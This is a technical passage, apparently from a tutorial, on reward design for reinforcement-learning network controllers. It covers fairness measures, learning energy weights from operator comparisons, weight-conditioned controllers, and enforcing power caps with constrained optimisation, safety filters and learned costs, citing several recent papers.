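| Generalised Gini | 26.7 | 30.0 | 26.3 | B |

Four of the five measures agree with the operator, but training on them would produce very different controllers. Jain's index is unsuitable as a reward on its own and is better kept for reports, because a network that gives both areas 5 Mbit/s gets a perfect score. The index also falls from 0.95 to 0.90 when the centre's speed in segment B rises from 40 to 50 Mbit/s, although nobody loses anything.

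The worst-off measure depends only on the slowest user. By this measure, cutting the centre from 40 to 27 Mbit/s to raise the outskirts from 25 to 26 would be an improvement. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) note in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that this measure often leads to inefficient results overall.

The Gini function gives the same scores here as a weighted sum with 2/3 on the outskirts, because the outskirts are slower in all three segments. The scores can differ when the centre is slower, as on the night of a football match. Suppose one setting gives the centre 12 Mbit/s and the outskirts 40, and another gives them 25 and 30. The fixed weights score the first setting higher, 30.7 to 28.3. The Gini function scores the second higher, 26.7 to 21.3, because it puts the larger weight on the centre. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective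 Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with fixed weights using an imaginary delivery company. Its engineers raise the reward for deliveries to neglected places, and the controller starts neglecting other places.

The sum of logarithms adjusts its weights continuously, because an extra Mbit/s adds about $1/x$ to the score of a user who already has $x$. In segment A, one more Mbit/s therefore counts six times as much on the outskirts as in the centre, and in segment B only 1.6 times as much. Fan and colleagues point out another advantage, which is that rescaling one user's results does not change which outcome is best. However, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an area with no service would outweigh everything else. The engineer has to set a floor, and should probably treat an outage as a breach of a limit anyway.

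Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, use a family of functions that connects several of these measures. Each user contributes

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

and the score is the sum. With $\alpha = 0$ it is total speed, at $\alpha = 1$ the logarithm takes the formula's place, and as $\alpha$ grows the result approaches the worst-off measure. Segment B overtakes A at an $\alpha$ of about 0.27. The operator's choice of B therefore rules out values below that but cannot distinguish a mild concern for equality from an extreme one.

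The Pigou-Dalton principle, a widely accepted test, requires welfare to rise when a better-off user transfers something to a worse-off one without reversing their order. Logarithms and the Gini function pass this test, but the total does not. The move from A to B is not such a transfer, because the centre loses 20 Mbit/s and the outskirts gain only 15. The principle does not specify how much loss is acceptable, so the operators have to decide.

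### Working out an energy weight from two choices

Energy needs a weight too, and few operators could name one. Two comparisons are enough to narrow it down, once the engineer has settled on a formula. Take the sum of logarithms minus $w$ points per kilowatt-hour:

$$U = \ln x_{\text{centre}} + \ln x_{\text{outskirts}} - w \times \text{kWh}$$

Segment A scores $6.397 - 8w$, B scores $6.908 - 10w$ and C scores $6.492 - 6w$. If the operator prefers B to A, then

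$$6.908 - 10w > 6.397 - 8w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w < 0.255$$

If the same operator prefers C to B, then

$$6.492 - 6w > 6.908 - 10w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > 0.104$$

The lower bound, a weight of 0.104, makes a kilowatt-hour worth an 11% increase in one area's speed, and the upper bound, 0.255, makes it worth a 29% increase. An operator can judge whether that range sounds right.

Comparing A with C would not narrow the range, because C has the higher sum of logarithms and uses less energy. The comparison is still a useful check, because an operator who picks A over C cares about something the formula omits.

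The best next question splits the remaining range for $w$ roughly in half. A new segment D, with 35 Mbit/s in the centre, 20 Mbit/s on the outskirts and 8 kWh, scores the same as B when $w$ is 0.178. The weight therefore lies between 0.104 and 0.178 if the operator picks B, and between 0.178 and 0.255 if they pick D.

This reasoning assumes that no answer is a mistake. With repeated answers, the engineer can use the Bradley-Terry formula instead, which expects some inconsistency. Suppose operators choose B over A 70% of the time and C over B 80% of the time. The formula then has two unknowns, $w$ and a scale $k$ that expresses how decisively people respond to a difference in $U$:

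$$k\,(0.511 - 2w) = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \qquad k\,(4w - 0.416) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}$$

The solution is $w \approx 0.17$ and $k \approx 5$.

The weight $w$ is valid only for the formula used to derive it. With the Gini function in place of the logarithms, the same two choices put $w$ between 0.92 and 1.67, in different units. Both formulas and the worst-off measure fit both choices, so the engineer cannot tell from these segments which formula is right. To find out, the engineer needs pairs that the formulas rank differently. For example, if two segments use the same energy, the logarithmic formula ranks 60 and 20 Mbit/s above 35 and 25, while the worst-off measure ranks them the other way round.

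### A controller that takes the weights as an input

A company may want to save energy when electricity is expensive and protect service during a festival. A controller trained on a reward that adds these objectives together with fixed weights has to learn again each time the priorities change. Keeping the objectives separate avoids this.

To keep the objectives separate, the reward model outputs one number per objective at each step instead of a single reward. The controller receives the objectives' weights as input along with the measurements, and it trains with many different weights. It estimates a separate return for each objective and chooses the action with the highest weighted total.

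Suppose that in some state, high power has an estimated return of 10 for service and −8 for energy, while low power has 7 and −3. With weights of 0.7 for service and 0.3 for energy, high power scores 4.6 and low power 4.0, so the controller chooses high power. If the operator changes both weights to 0.5, high power scores 1 and low power 2, and the controller switches to low power without retraining. In practice, the estimates also depend on the weights, because the weights affect the controller's later actions.

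Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train such a controller from comparisons. Their method, Pb-MORL, attaches a list of weights $\lambda$ to every question, so that the teacher states which segment would be better if the objectives counted that much. If $\hat{\mathbf R}(B)$ is the list of predicted totals for segment B, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

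$$P(B \succ A \mid \lambda) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda \cdot (\hat{\mathbf R}(B) - \hat{\mathbf R}(A))}}$$

where the dot means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the products. In each round of questions, the program draws 300 pairs of segments and 10 lists of weights and asks about every combination, which makes 3,000 answers. It then refits the reward model and rescores the stored experience, as PEBBLE does.

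One of the test tasks was a simulated energy store. The controller received the stored energy, renewable generation, demand and electricity price, and set how much to charge or discharge. The two objectives were to spend less on electricity and to make the store last longer by discharging it less often. In another task, a car on a simulated three-lane highway had to drive fast, stay in the right-hand lane and avoid collisions.

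The baseline was the same learning algorithm trained on the true rewards. Mu and colleagues report that Pb-MORL beat it on both tasks in expected utility, the average weighted score over randomly drawn weights. On hypervolume, which measures how wide a range of good trade-offs a method finds, Pb-MORL matched the baseline on the energy task and beat it on the highway task. The paper's curves average five training runs.

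This result is surprising because the comparisons contained no information that the baseline lacked. A scripted teacher, rather than a person, calculated every answer from the same true rewards that the baseline received. Mu and colleagues suggest that preferences guide learning more flexibly in a complex, random environment. They say the baseline may have fixed on speed early on the highway and then had to relearn after collisions.

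A simpler possibility is that the learned reward was easier to optimise. The true reward deducts a point when a collision happens, whereas a model fitted to whole segments can spread the penalty over the risky moves before it, much as a good shaping potential does. Better tuning might also have fixed the baseline's poor performance. Either way, the result concerns training towards goals that were already written down.

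These questions would also be hard to answer, because few operators could say which hour would be better if energy counted for exactly 30%, let alone do so 3,000 times a round. An engineer can avoid most of this work by keeping speed and energy as measured outputs and learning only what the instruments don't measure, such as how much users mind sudden changes in speed.

### Switching between ready-made controllers

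A company may prefer to switch between a few controllers it has already approved. *Objective-Aware Policy Orchestration for O-RAN Service Provisioning* (Racedo, Jaumard and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated mobile network. Four ready-made programs could each decide how to route service requests and where to process them. One took the shortest path, one minimised delay, one minimised energy, and one was a reinforcement-learning controller. Before each control window, a selector received the operator's current objective, recent measurements and a traffic forecast, and picked one program for the whole window.

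The objective could be the share of requests served, energy, delay, congestion or a balance of these. If the outcome met all the hard requirements, its score was

$$0.75 \times \text{main objective} + 0.25 \times \text{other measures} - 0.05 \text{ if the program changed}$$

Outcomes that broke a requirement scored below zero, so no saving elsewhere could make up for a breach.

| Way of choosing the program | Score | Requests served | Energy per window (Wh) |
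|---|---|---|---|
| Learned selector using decision trees | 0.751 | 97.1% | 17,313 |
| Always shortest path | 0.720 | 95.3% | 17,048 |
| Always the reinforcement-learning program | 0.711 | 94.8% | 16,751 |
| Hand-written selection rules | 0.705 | 96.0% | 16,783 |
| Learned selector using a linear formula | 0.685 | 93.6% | 16,706 |
| Always minimum delay | 0.674 | 95.0% | 17,234 |
| Always minimum energy | 0.654 | 86.0% | 14,883 |

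The tree-based selector did best, but the linear selector and the hand-written rules both did worse than always running the shortest-path program. Adapting to the operator's objective therefore does not guarantee a better result, and the selector needs testing against the best fixed choice. Racedo and colleagues also started every candidate from the same conditions in each window, so a selector's earlier choices did not affect later windows. The operator's objectives came as structured settings, and no one gave feedback on the results.

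Four programs are much easier to inspect than a controller that accepts any mixture of weights, but they give the operator only four behaviours. A company with a weight-conditioned controller can get part of the inspection benefit by offering operators a few tested settings instead of an unrestricted slider.

### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Neither a slider nor a set of presets helps if the good compromise lies where no weighted sum would choose it. Suppose the radio controller has only three settings, all with the same energy use:

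| Setting | Centre (Mbit/s) | Outskirts (Mbit/s) | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre first | 60 | 10 | 6.40 |
| Outskirts first | 10 | 60 | 6.40 |
| Even | 32 | 32 | 6.93 |

If the centre has weight $\lambda$ and the outskirts have $1 - \lambda$, the settings score $10 + 50\lambda$, $60 - 50\lambda$ and 32. The better of the first two always scores at least 35, so no value of $\lambda$ selects the even setting. An operator moving the slider would see the network jump from one extreme to the other at $\lambda = 0.5$.

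The controller could also alternate between the two extreme settings. If it spends half its seconds in each, both areas average 35 Mbit/s over the hour, which beats the even setting. Siddique and colleagues prove that, for welfare functions such as the generalised Gini, some policy that is optimal for a weighted sum also achieves the best welfare. Kim and colleagues warn that trying out different weights will not generally find that policy. The example shows how both can be true. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the alternating policy ties with the two extremes at 35, so a program that maximises only the weighted sum could return an extreme instead of the fair policy.

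Alternating between settings from second to second is harmless as long as applications can smooth it out, but a household that gets 10 Mbit/s tonight gains little from getting 60 tomorrow. Fan and colleagues distinguish the welfare of the average outcome from the average welfare of each outcome. When the settings alternate by evening, the logarithms of the long-run average speeds add up to 7.11, above the even setting's 6.93, but the logarithms of each evening's speeds add up to only 6.40. The engineer has to choose the period over which the network must be fair, and the operators' segments should cover that period.

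Fan and colleagues chose to calculate the welfare of each possible outcome and maximise the average, which they proved is computationally hard. When welfare is the geometric mean of users' results, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum of the results' logarithms, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in every case unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. This holds even when nothing in the environment is random.

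A fair decision depends on what each user has already received. Siddique and colleagues give an example with Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, in which one user has 10 points so far and the other has none. The controller can now give 10 points to the second user, or 5 to each. On the new points alone, the first option scores 2 and the second 5. With the earlier points included, the totals are (10, 10) or (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so giving all 10 new points to the second user is fairer.

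The controller's state therefore needs a running total for each user, just as it needs the power already used in the hour. The engineer can then set each second's reward to the change in the hour's welfare score. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final score because the intermediate scores cancel, as the terms of a potential do.

Experiments suggest that fairness need not reduce the total return much, at least in small simulations. Kim and colleagues trained controllers from 300 recorded runs of random movement in a maze with three goals, each representing one objective. Maximising the sum of logarithms instead of the total return raised Jain's index from 0.500 to 0.996, which is near-perfect equality, and lowered the total return by about 5%, from 0.086 to 0.082. The loss in a real network depends on how much capacity it takes to serve the worse-off users, and could be far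 larger for a remote valley.

Siddique and colleagues trained controllers that take Gini weights as an input and tested them on three simulated tasks: protecting two endangered species, gathering resources, and advertising seven products. Their controllers got higher welfare scores than earlier methods that accept changing weights. In the gathering task, the version that remembered past rewards and chose its actions partly at random had the highest welfare but less equal results than their other controllers, because it collected more overall. Reporting only inequality would have made this version look worse than the others.

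None of those experiments used comparisons. Siddique and colleagues mention a 2023 method, FPbRL, that learns fair policies from preferences without access to the true rewards.

### When an operator declines to rank

Comparisons that ask about one objective at a time can reveal compromises that a weighted sum misses. In the example above, the even setting is better for the centre than "outskirts first" and better for the outskirts than "centre first", so neither extreme beats it in both areas. Mu and colleagues prove that comparisons on each objective separately are enough to find every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives. Their procedure compares every pair of policies, which is impossible for a real controller, and somebody still has to choose among the policies it finds.

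Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that Pb-MORL in effect reduces the problem to a single objective, because every question comes with weights. They show the expert two segments without weights and accept four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. They treat "incomparable" as evidence that the objectives conflict, whereas Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that people couldn't compare.

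Their model gives each answer a score. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first segment's advantage on two objectives. The scores are

$$h_{\text{first}} = \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2} \qquad h_{\text{second}} = -\frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2} \qquad h_{\text{equal}} = a \qquad h_{\text{incomparable}} = g\,\frac{|\delta_1 - \delta_2|}{\sqrt 2} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ express how readily the expert gives the last two answers and $g$ how sensitive they are to conflict. The probability of each answer is $e^h$ divided by the sum of $e^h$ over all four. If one segment is slightly better on both objectives, the conflict score stays low. If it is much better on one and much worse on the other, that score dominates.

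If the value of each area's service is the logarithm of speed, B's advantage over A is −0.41 in the centre and 0.92 on the outskirts. With $g = 2$, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, the model predicts "incomparable" 67% of the time, B 13%, A 8% and "equal" 11%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model allows only A or B as an answer, so it would have to treat hesitation between them as noise.

Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes the model harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a loss that is convex in the differences $\delta$. Training can therefore stop at a misleading fit, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference between two totals. The engineer also has to know the number of objectives in advance. The controller still has to divide the capacity every second, so if people often answer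 "incomparable", the question should go to someone with the authority to settle it.

### Fairness between whom

All the formulas so far assume that the engineer has already decided who counts as a user. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 papers on learned control of several junctions and finds only two whose rewards took account of pedestrians. Its own reward counts people instead of vehicles, giving everyone a weight of 1. At each step, the reward is minus the number of people the signals are delaying, whether they are waiting to cross or sitting in a car or bus moving slower than 5 km/h.

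The controller was tested on a simulated stretch of a Melbourne street with three junctions. The table shows averages over 20 runs with moderate traffic.

| Controller | Delay per vehicle (s) | Wait per pedestrian (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed signals, timed for vehicle flow | 166 | 317 |
| CMRM, a rival learned controller | 156 | 46 |
| Zhang and colleagues' controller | 98 | 77 |

The controller cut total delay across all travellers by 36.75% compared with the fixed signals, and by 37.16% in simulated rush-hour traffic. Pedestrians waited much less than with fixed signals, but 31 seconds longer than they would have under CMRM. Zhang and colleagues think the controller favoured vehicles because far more people were travelling in them.

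Whether that is fair depends on the measure. The new controller still does better on the worst-off measure when it is applied to the two groups' averages, because vehicles wait 156 seconds under CMRM. But the reward is a plain sum, so one person waiting five minutes counts the same as ten people waiting 30 seconds each, and a second in a dry car counts the same as a second in the rain. The designers chose the weights of 1, and the study collected no human feedback that could have supported or changed them.

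The radio example has the same problem, because the sum of logarithms weighted both areas equally. If the centre has nine times as many households as the outskirts, and each household gets its area's average speed, then summing over households gives A a score of $9 \ln 60 + \ln 10 = 39.2$ and B a score of $9 \ln 40 + \ln 25 = 36.4$. B scores higher only if the centre has fewer than about 2.3 times as many households. An area's average can also hide differences within it, since an average of 25 Mbit/s on the outskirts might mean 45 for one street and 5 for another.

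An operator who chooses B over A is expressing the company's preference. Residents of the outskirts have not agreed to that choice, and neither have residents of the centre, who lose a third of their speed. Residents may care about things that the operator's screen does not show, such as whether a call drops on the road home or whether the bill goes up. The company has to ask them, because neither a lack of complaints nor a lack of overrides proves approval. It could show residents of both areas the same segments, describe each speed by what it allows them to do, and record the answers separately for each area.

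The answers will probably conflict, as operators' answers sometimes do. Mu and colleagues suggest treating such conflicts as differences in weights, so that one controller can serve people with different priorities. That suits a car, which can drive cautiously for one owner and briskly for another. But the two areas of the radio network share one power budget, so the weights the company enters will apply to both.

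## Keeping the controller within legal and technical limits

Weights represent how much of one thing the company would give up for another, so they cannot express a licensed power cap, which allows no trade-off. Engineers often try to enforce a cap by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each breach. Suppose the radio controller earns 5 points in an hour if it keeps to the cap and 8 if it breaches it. With a penalty of 2, a breach still earns 6 points, so the controller will breach the cap.

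Any penalty above 3 would reverse the ranking in that hour. During a festival, when the extra power might be worth 6 points, the penalty would have to exceed 6. The average penalty also depends on how likely a breach is. With a penalty of 4, an action that earns 8 points and causes a breach half the time loses an average of 2 points to the penalty, so it still scores higher than complying.

A penalty of 1,000 would deter nearly all breaches, but it would also keep the controller far below the cap. An action with a 1% chance of an accidental breach would lose 10 points on average, which is more than an hour of good service is worth. The penalty would also make the rewards vary so much that the learning algorithm could hardly distinguish good service from mediocre service.

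### A limit in the problem itself

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the cost separate from the reward. The controller has to solve

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Bigr] \le b$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $b$ is the threshold and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an expected value. There can be several costs, each with its own threshold.

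Most learning algorithms solve this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a penalty that the program adjusts during training. The controller maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. After each round of training, the program measures the average cost $\hat C$ and updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - b)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the controller is over the threshold and falls while it is under.

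Suppose the threshold allows breaches in 10% of hours, the cost is 1 for each hour with a breach, and $\eta$ is 1.

| Round | $\lambda$ | Value of a breach | Value of complying | Controller's choice | Change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 5 | Breach every hour | +0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 7.1 | 5 | Breach every hour | +0.9 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 5 | Breach every hour | +0.9 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 5 | Breach every hour | +0.9 |
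| 5 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5 | Never breach | −0.1 |

The multiplier then falls by 0.1 per round until it reaches 2.9 in round 12, and the controller breaches every hour again. From then on it breaches in one round out of ten. The average breach rate is exactly 10%, but an engineer who stopped training after round 12 would deploy a controller that always breaches.

Real controllers change more gradually, but they also swing above and below the threshold. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) tested a standard multiplier method on 12 simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25 per run. Although the method had access to the true cost, its controllers averaged more than 25 on five tasks. A variant that also responds to the current size and trend of the breach exceeded the limit on only one task.

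Fixing the multiplier at the right value does not guarantee the best policy, which in the example breaches in exactly 10% of hours. The controller always breaches if the multiplier is fixed below 3 and never breaches if it is fixed above 3. At exactly 3, all policies score the same, including the one that always breaches. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that in some constrained problems, every reward that makes the best permitted policy optimal also makes a forbidden one optimal.

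They also prove that one penalty may not work for two different goals. Breaching in 10% of hours is an optimal choice only with a penalty of 3 on an ordinary night, and only with a penalty of 6 during the festival. The 10% threshold is the same on both nights, so an engineer can reuse it when the company's goals change, but not the penalty.

### An average is not a rule for every hour

The controller in the example satisfies its constraint even though it breaches the cap in one hour out of ten, or 876 hours a year. If the licence applies to every hour, each of those breaches is unlawful, so the engineer has chosen the wrong constraint.

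Setting the threshold to zero is closer to what the law requires, because only a controller that never breaches has an average cost of zero. But training only approximates the solution. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, trained controllers with a threshold of zero and the true cost. On a simulated swimming task, even the best of several training runs breached the limit in 3.91% of steps.

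Discounting can weaken the limit further because it shrinks later costs as well as later rewards. For an hourly cap, the engineer should add up the cost over the hour without discounting.

It also helps if the controller's state includes the remaining budget, as it does in the radio example. Low and colleagues tested a method that does this, but its controllers still exceeded the limit on three of the 12 tasks. Averages over several controllers can also hide bad ones. On a task with a rolling ball, the standard multiplier method averaged a cost of 17.8 over eight training runs, with a standard deviation of 28.9. With a spread that wide, at least one of the eight controllers must have averaged more than 25.

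### Checking each action before it takes effect

A filter is a separate program that checks each action the controller proposes against the limit before the equipment carries it out. If the action is not allowed, the filter either blocks it, so the controller has to choose another, or replaces it with the closest permitted one. Researchers often call this kind of filter a shield.

The power cap is well suited to a filter. After $t$ minutes, with $U_t$ of the hour's 6,000 watt-minutes used and 80 W reserved for basic coverage in each remaining minute, the amount the controller is free to spend is

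$$h_t = 6{,}000 - U_t - 80\,(60 - t)$$

The remaining allowance $h_t$ starts at 1,200 watt-minutes, and each minute at $P$ watts reduces it by $P - 80$. The simplest filter allows any power for which $P - 80 \le h_t$. If the controller continuously commands 110 W, the filter cuts the power to 80 W after 40 minutes.

A control barrier function avoids the sudden drop by limiting how quickly the system may approach the boundary. For example, the filter could let the controller spend at most a tenth of the remaining amount each minute:

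$$P - 80 \le 0.1\,h_t$$

The controller then gets 110 W for 31 minutes, about 90 W in the 41st minute, and 81 W in the last minute. At the end of the hour, 13 of the 6,000 watt-minutes are left over.

Both filters enforce the cap, but neither reserves power for the crowd leaving a football match at minute 45. The controller has to learn to do that, and it will learn more easily if the filter is active during training. The training log should record the power the network actually used. If the filter replaces 110 W with 80 W and the log shows 110 W, the learning algorithm will attribute the results of 80 W to 110 W.

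#### The model behind the filter

Low and colleagues note that shields need an explicit rule and a suitable model of the system, and that barrier functions need known or reliably modelled dynamics. The model for the power cap is simple addition plus the assumption that 80 W is always enough to keep every area connected. Suppose a fault raises that minimum to 85 W at minute 40, just after the simple filter has let the controller use all the energy not reserved for the old minimum. The network now needs 1,700 watt-minutes to keep every area connected but has only 1,600 left. No permitted action maintains full coverage, so the company must decide in advance what the network should do.

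Checking other limits requires a much more complex model. If a grid filter ran all 12,400 failure simulations on a single processor in each five-minute step, it would have 24 milliseconds for each simulation. Engineers can shorten the list of failures or use a rougher simulation, but the filter may then approve an action it should block.

The filter also has to cover every program whose commands count toward the limit. Lu and colleagues warn that control programs from different suppliers may act on the same radio resources and issue conflicting commands. If two programs share the 100 W cap and each has its own filter set to 100 W, together they can use 200 W. The filter should therefore be applied after their commands are combined.

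#### What a filter costs

A filter reduces performance whenever it replaces a lawful action with a worse one. Measurement error is a common cause. If the power meter may read 2% too low, the filter has to stop at a reading of 5,882 watt-minutes to be sure of staying below 6,000. The controller therefore loses 118 watt-minutes every hour, even when the meter is accurate. Basic coverage takes 4,800 watt-minutes, so this margin is almost 10% of the 1,200 that the controller can allocate freely.

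Delayed measurements and uncertain forecasts require further margins. An engineer can measure the total loss of performance by running the same controller in simulation with and without the filter, and can count how often the filter intervenes. If it intervenes constantly, the controller has probably not learned the limit.

### Limits that operators recognise but cannot write down

Some limits can't be written as a formula. Low and colleagues give the example of a car leaving its lane to avoid a pothole, which may be acceptable at low speed but not at high speed or in bad weather. Similarly, a radio controller might save energy by leaving a hospital with only one active cell. Operators might accept this on a calm night with a technician nearby but not during a storm. Even if operators couldn't list every condition, they could mark recorded hours of operation as acceptable or unacceptable.

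A program can learn a cost from such labels. The difficulty is that an operator labels a whole segment, while the learning algorithm needs a cost for each step. In the method that Chirra and colleagues propose, a segment counts as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The probability that a segment is safe is therefore the product of the probabilities for its steps:

$$p(\text{segment}) = \prod_t p_t$$

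Training on this product directly is unstable because it becomes tiny in long segments. With 500 steps, each 99% likely to be safe, it is only 0.7%. Instead, the program gives each step the label of its whole segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. An unsafe step always gets the right label, while a harmless step gets the wrong one whenever something else in the segment was unsafe. If a step occurs $n_s$ times in safe segments and $n_u$ times in unsafe ones, the best estimate of its probability of being safe is

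$$p = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_u}$$

The program assigns a cost of 1 to any step with a probability below one half, and 0 to the rest.

Suppose a radio controller often raises power in the town centre on match nights. The increase is harmless, but operators reject many of those hours because of dropped calls on the outskirts. If the increase appears in 30 rejected hours and 10 accepted ones, its estimated probability of being safe is 25%, and the program will treat it as a breach.

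These errors are only in the cautious direction. Chirra and colleagues prove that a controller that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The proof assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes and that every possible step appears in the labelled data. The resulting controller is overcautious. When the researchers relaxed the threshold on one task to compensate, performance improved, but the guarantee no longer held if they relaxed it too far.

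They tested the method on simulated robots, and a script supplied all the labels. The table shows six tasks in which each label covered a whole run and the limit was zero. In the first three, the robot had to stay out of certain areas, and in the other three it had to stay below a certain speed.

| Task | Return, learned cost | Return, known cost | Steps in breach, learned cost | Steps in breach, known cost |
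|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.90% | 0.40% |
| Car Circle | 9.4 | 14.3 | 0.54% | 0.84% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 16.1 | 22.6 | 0.01% | 3.91% |
| Half Cheetah | 2,113 | 2,787 | 0.06% | 0.42% |
| Hopper | 1,409 | 1,705 | 0.29% | 0.19% |
| Walker2d | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05% | 0.16% |

The comparison favours the known cost, because its figures come from the best training run and the others are averages over six runs. The learned cost usually reduced the return, as expected from its bias towards caution, but it did not always lead to more breaches.

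Labels on whole runs were not enough for the harder tasks. Four of these involved small obstacles that the robot touched only briefly, so the script labelled every step. It also labelled every step in three driving scenarios, where an untrained controller drove so badly that every longer segment would have been unsafe. If all the labels are the same, the program cannot identify which steps caused the problem.

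The learned cost also worked for a different robot. Chirra and colleagues left out the measurements that described the robot's own motion, then used a cost learned with a simple point-shaped robot to train a four-legged one. In the circle task, the four-legged robot had a return of 2.00 and breached the limit in 0.18% of steps, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% when it trained on the true cost. A company might likewise reuse a learned cost after replacing its transmitters, provided the cost depends on the service and not on the equipment.

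### Finding the step that made a segment unacceptable

Some behaviour becomes unacceptable only when it accumulates, such as restarting a radio cell twenty times in a night when one restart may be harmless. The method of Chirra and colleagues evaluates each step separately, and the engineer must supply the threshold.

TraCeS, Low and colleagues' method, learns without being given the cost or the threshold. Its neural network keeps a running summary of the segment so far and estimates the probability that no breach has happened yet. This estimate can only stay the same or fall, because later good behaviour does not undo a breach. TraCeS assigns blame to each step according to how much that step lowers the estimate.

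| Step | Probability of no breach so far | Share kept from the previous step | Cost ($-\ln$ of the share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Most of the blame falls on step 3. Step 4 gets little, although the segment is probably already in breach by then.

The engineer chooses what share of runs must be acceptable, and Low and colleagues use 90%. The program converts this share into a limit of $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105, on the average total cost, and trains the controller with a Lagrange multiplier. This limit is stricter than the 90% target. If nine runs out of ten have a probability of 1 of being acceptable and the tenth has 0.01, the average probability is just above 90%, but the average cost is 0.46, which exceeds the limit. Still, the target allows one unacceptable run in ten, just as the constraint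 in the radio example allows one unlawful hour in ten.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with scripted labels. Its controllers kept the average true cost below the limit of 25 on all 12. The table gives the return on four of the tasks, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task | Multiplier method with the true cost | Method of Chirra and colleagues, with the threshold known | TraCeS |
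|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle 1 | 18.3 (23.5) | 14.3 (33.8) | 17.4 (11.3) |
| Ant | 3,313 (14.4) | 2,221 (5.8) | 2,885 (19.5) |
| Hopper | 1,046 (29.1) | 1,578 (20.4) | 1,611 (17.1) |
| Walker2d | 2,682 (10.3) | 2,798 (0.3) | 2,211 (24.1) |

On Walker2d, the earlier method did better than TraCeS, with a higher return and almost no cost, though it used 15,227 labelled runs compared with 5,735 for TraCeS. Low and colleagues report average costs, not the share of runs over the limit. On the rolling-ball task, TraCeS had an average cost of 24.7, so many individual runs may have exceeded the limit of 25.

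Labelling each run also took more than one judgement. In the Ant task, the script checked every 20 steps whether the run was still acceptable, giving 50 answers per run and over 230,000 in total. A person could reduce this by marking only the first checkpoint at which a run had become unacceptable. When Low and colleagues allowed only 1,000 labelled runs per task, TraCeS still kept the average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, usually with a lower return.

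In a small test of TraCeS, a person labelled whether a simulated robot fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled runs for each training run, TraCeS avoided falls more often than the two alternatives. But seeing a robot fall is much easier than judging whether a network has taken an unacceptable risk.

### Comparisons for service, labels for safety

An operator may prefer a segment because it gives excellent service and still consider it unsafe. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) therefore have people compare two segments on how well the controller does its task and label each segment as safe or unsafe.

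Their method, PreSA, learns from recordings and fits neither a reward model nor a cost model. It starts with a policy that imitates the recordings, then adjusts it to make the actions in preferred segments more likely, as contrastive preference learning does. The safety labels enter through a constraint:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\nu \ge 0}\; L_{\text{pref}}(\pi) + \nu\,\bigl(\delta - \bar p(\pi)\bigr)$$

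$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the loss on the comparisons, and $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier. To calculate $\bar p$, the program scores each segment by how much more likely its actions have become under the new policy, relative to the average segment. A safe segment should score high and an unsafe one low, so a score of 2 counts as 88% correct for a safe segment and 12% for an unsafe one. The average of these percentages over all segments is $\bar p$, which must reach a target $\delta$ such as 0.95.

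This constraint concerns how well the policy separates safe recordings from unsafe ones, not how often the controller breaches a limit. Gong and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the policy will separate new recordings of the same kind about as well. They conclude that the policy will very probably remain safe in use, but the proof does not show this, because a controller that chooses its own actions may reach situations that the recordings do not contain.

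They first tested PreSA on 38 simulated robot and driving tasks, using a script to answer 10,000 comparisons per task and label the segments. Costs are scaled so that the limit is 1, and PreSA stayed below it on 31 tasks. The table compares PreSA with a version of Safe RLHF, which was designed for language models and fits separate reward and cost models.

| Group of tasks | PreSA, return | PreSA, cost | Safe RLHF, return | Safe RLHF, cost |
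|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (21 robot tasks) | 0.25 | 1.23 | 0.32 | 1.70 |
| BulletGym (8 robot tasks) | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.49 |
| MetaDrive (9 driving tasks) | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 1.25 |

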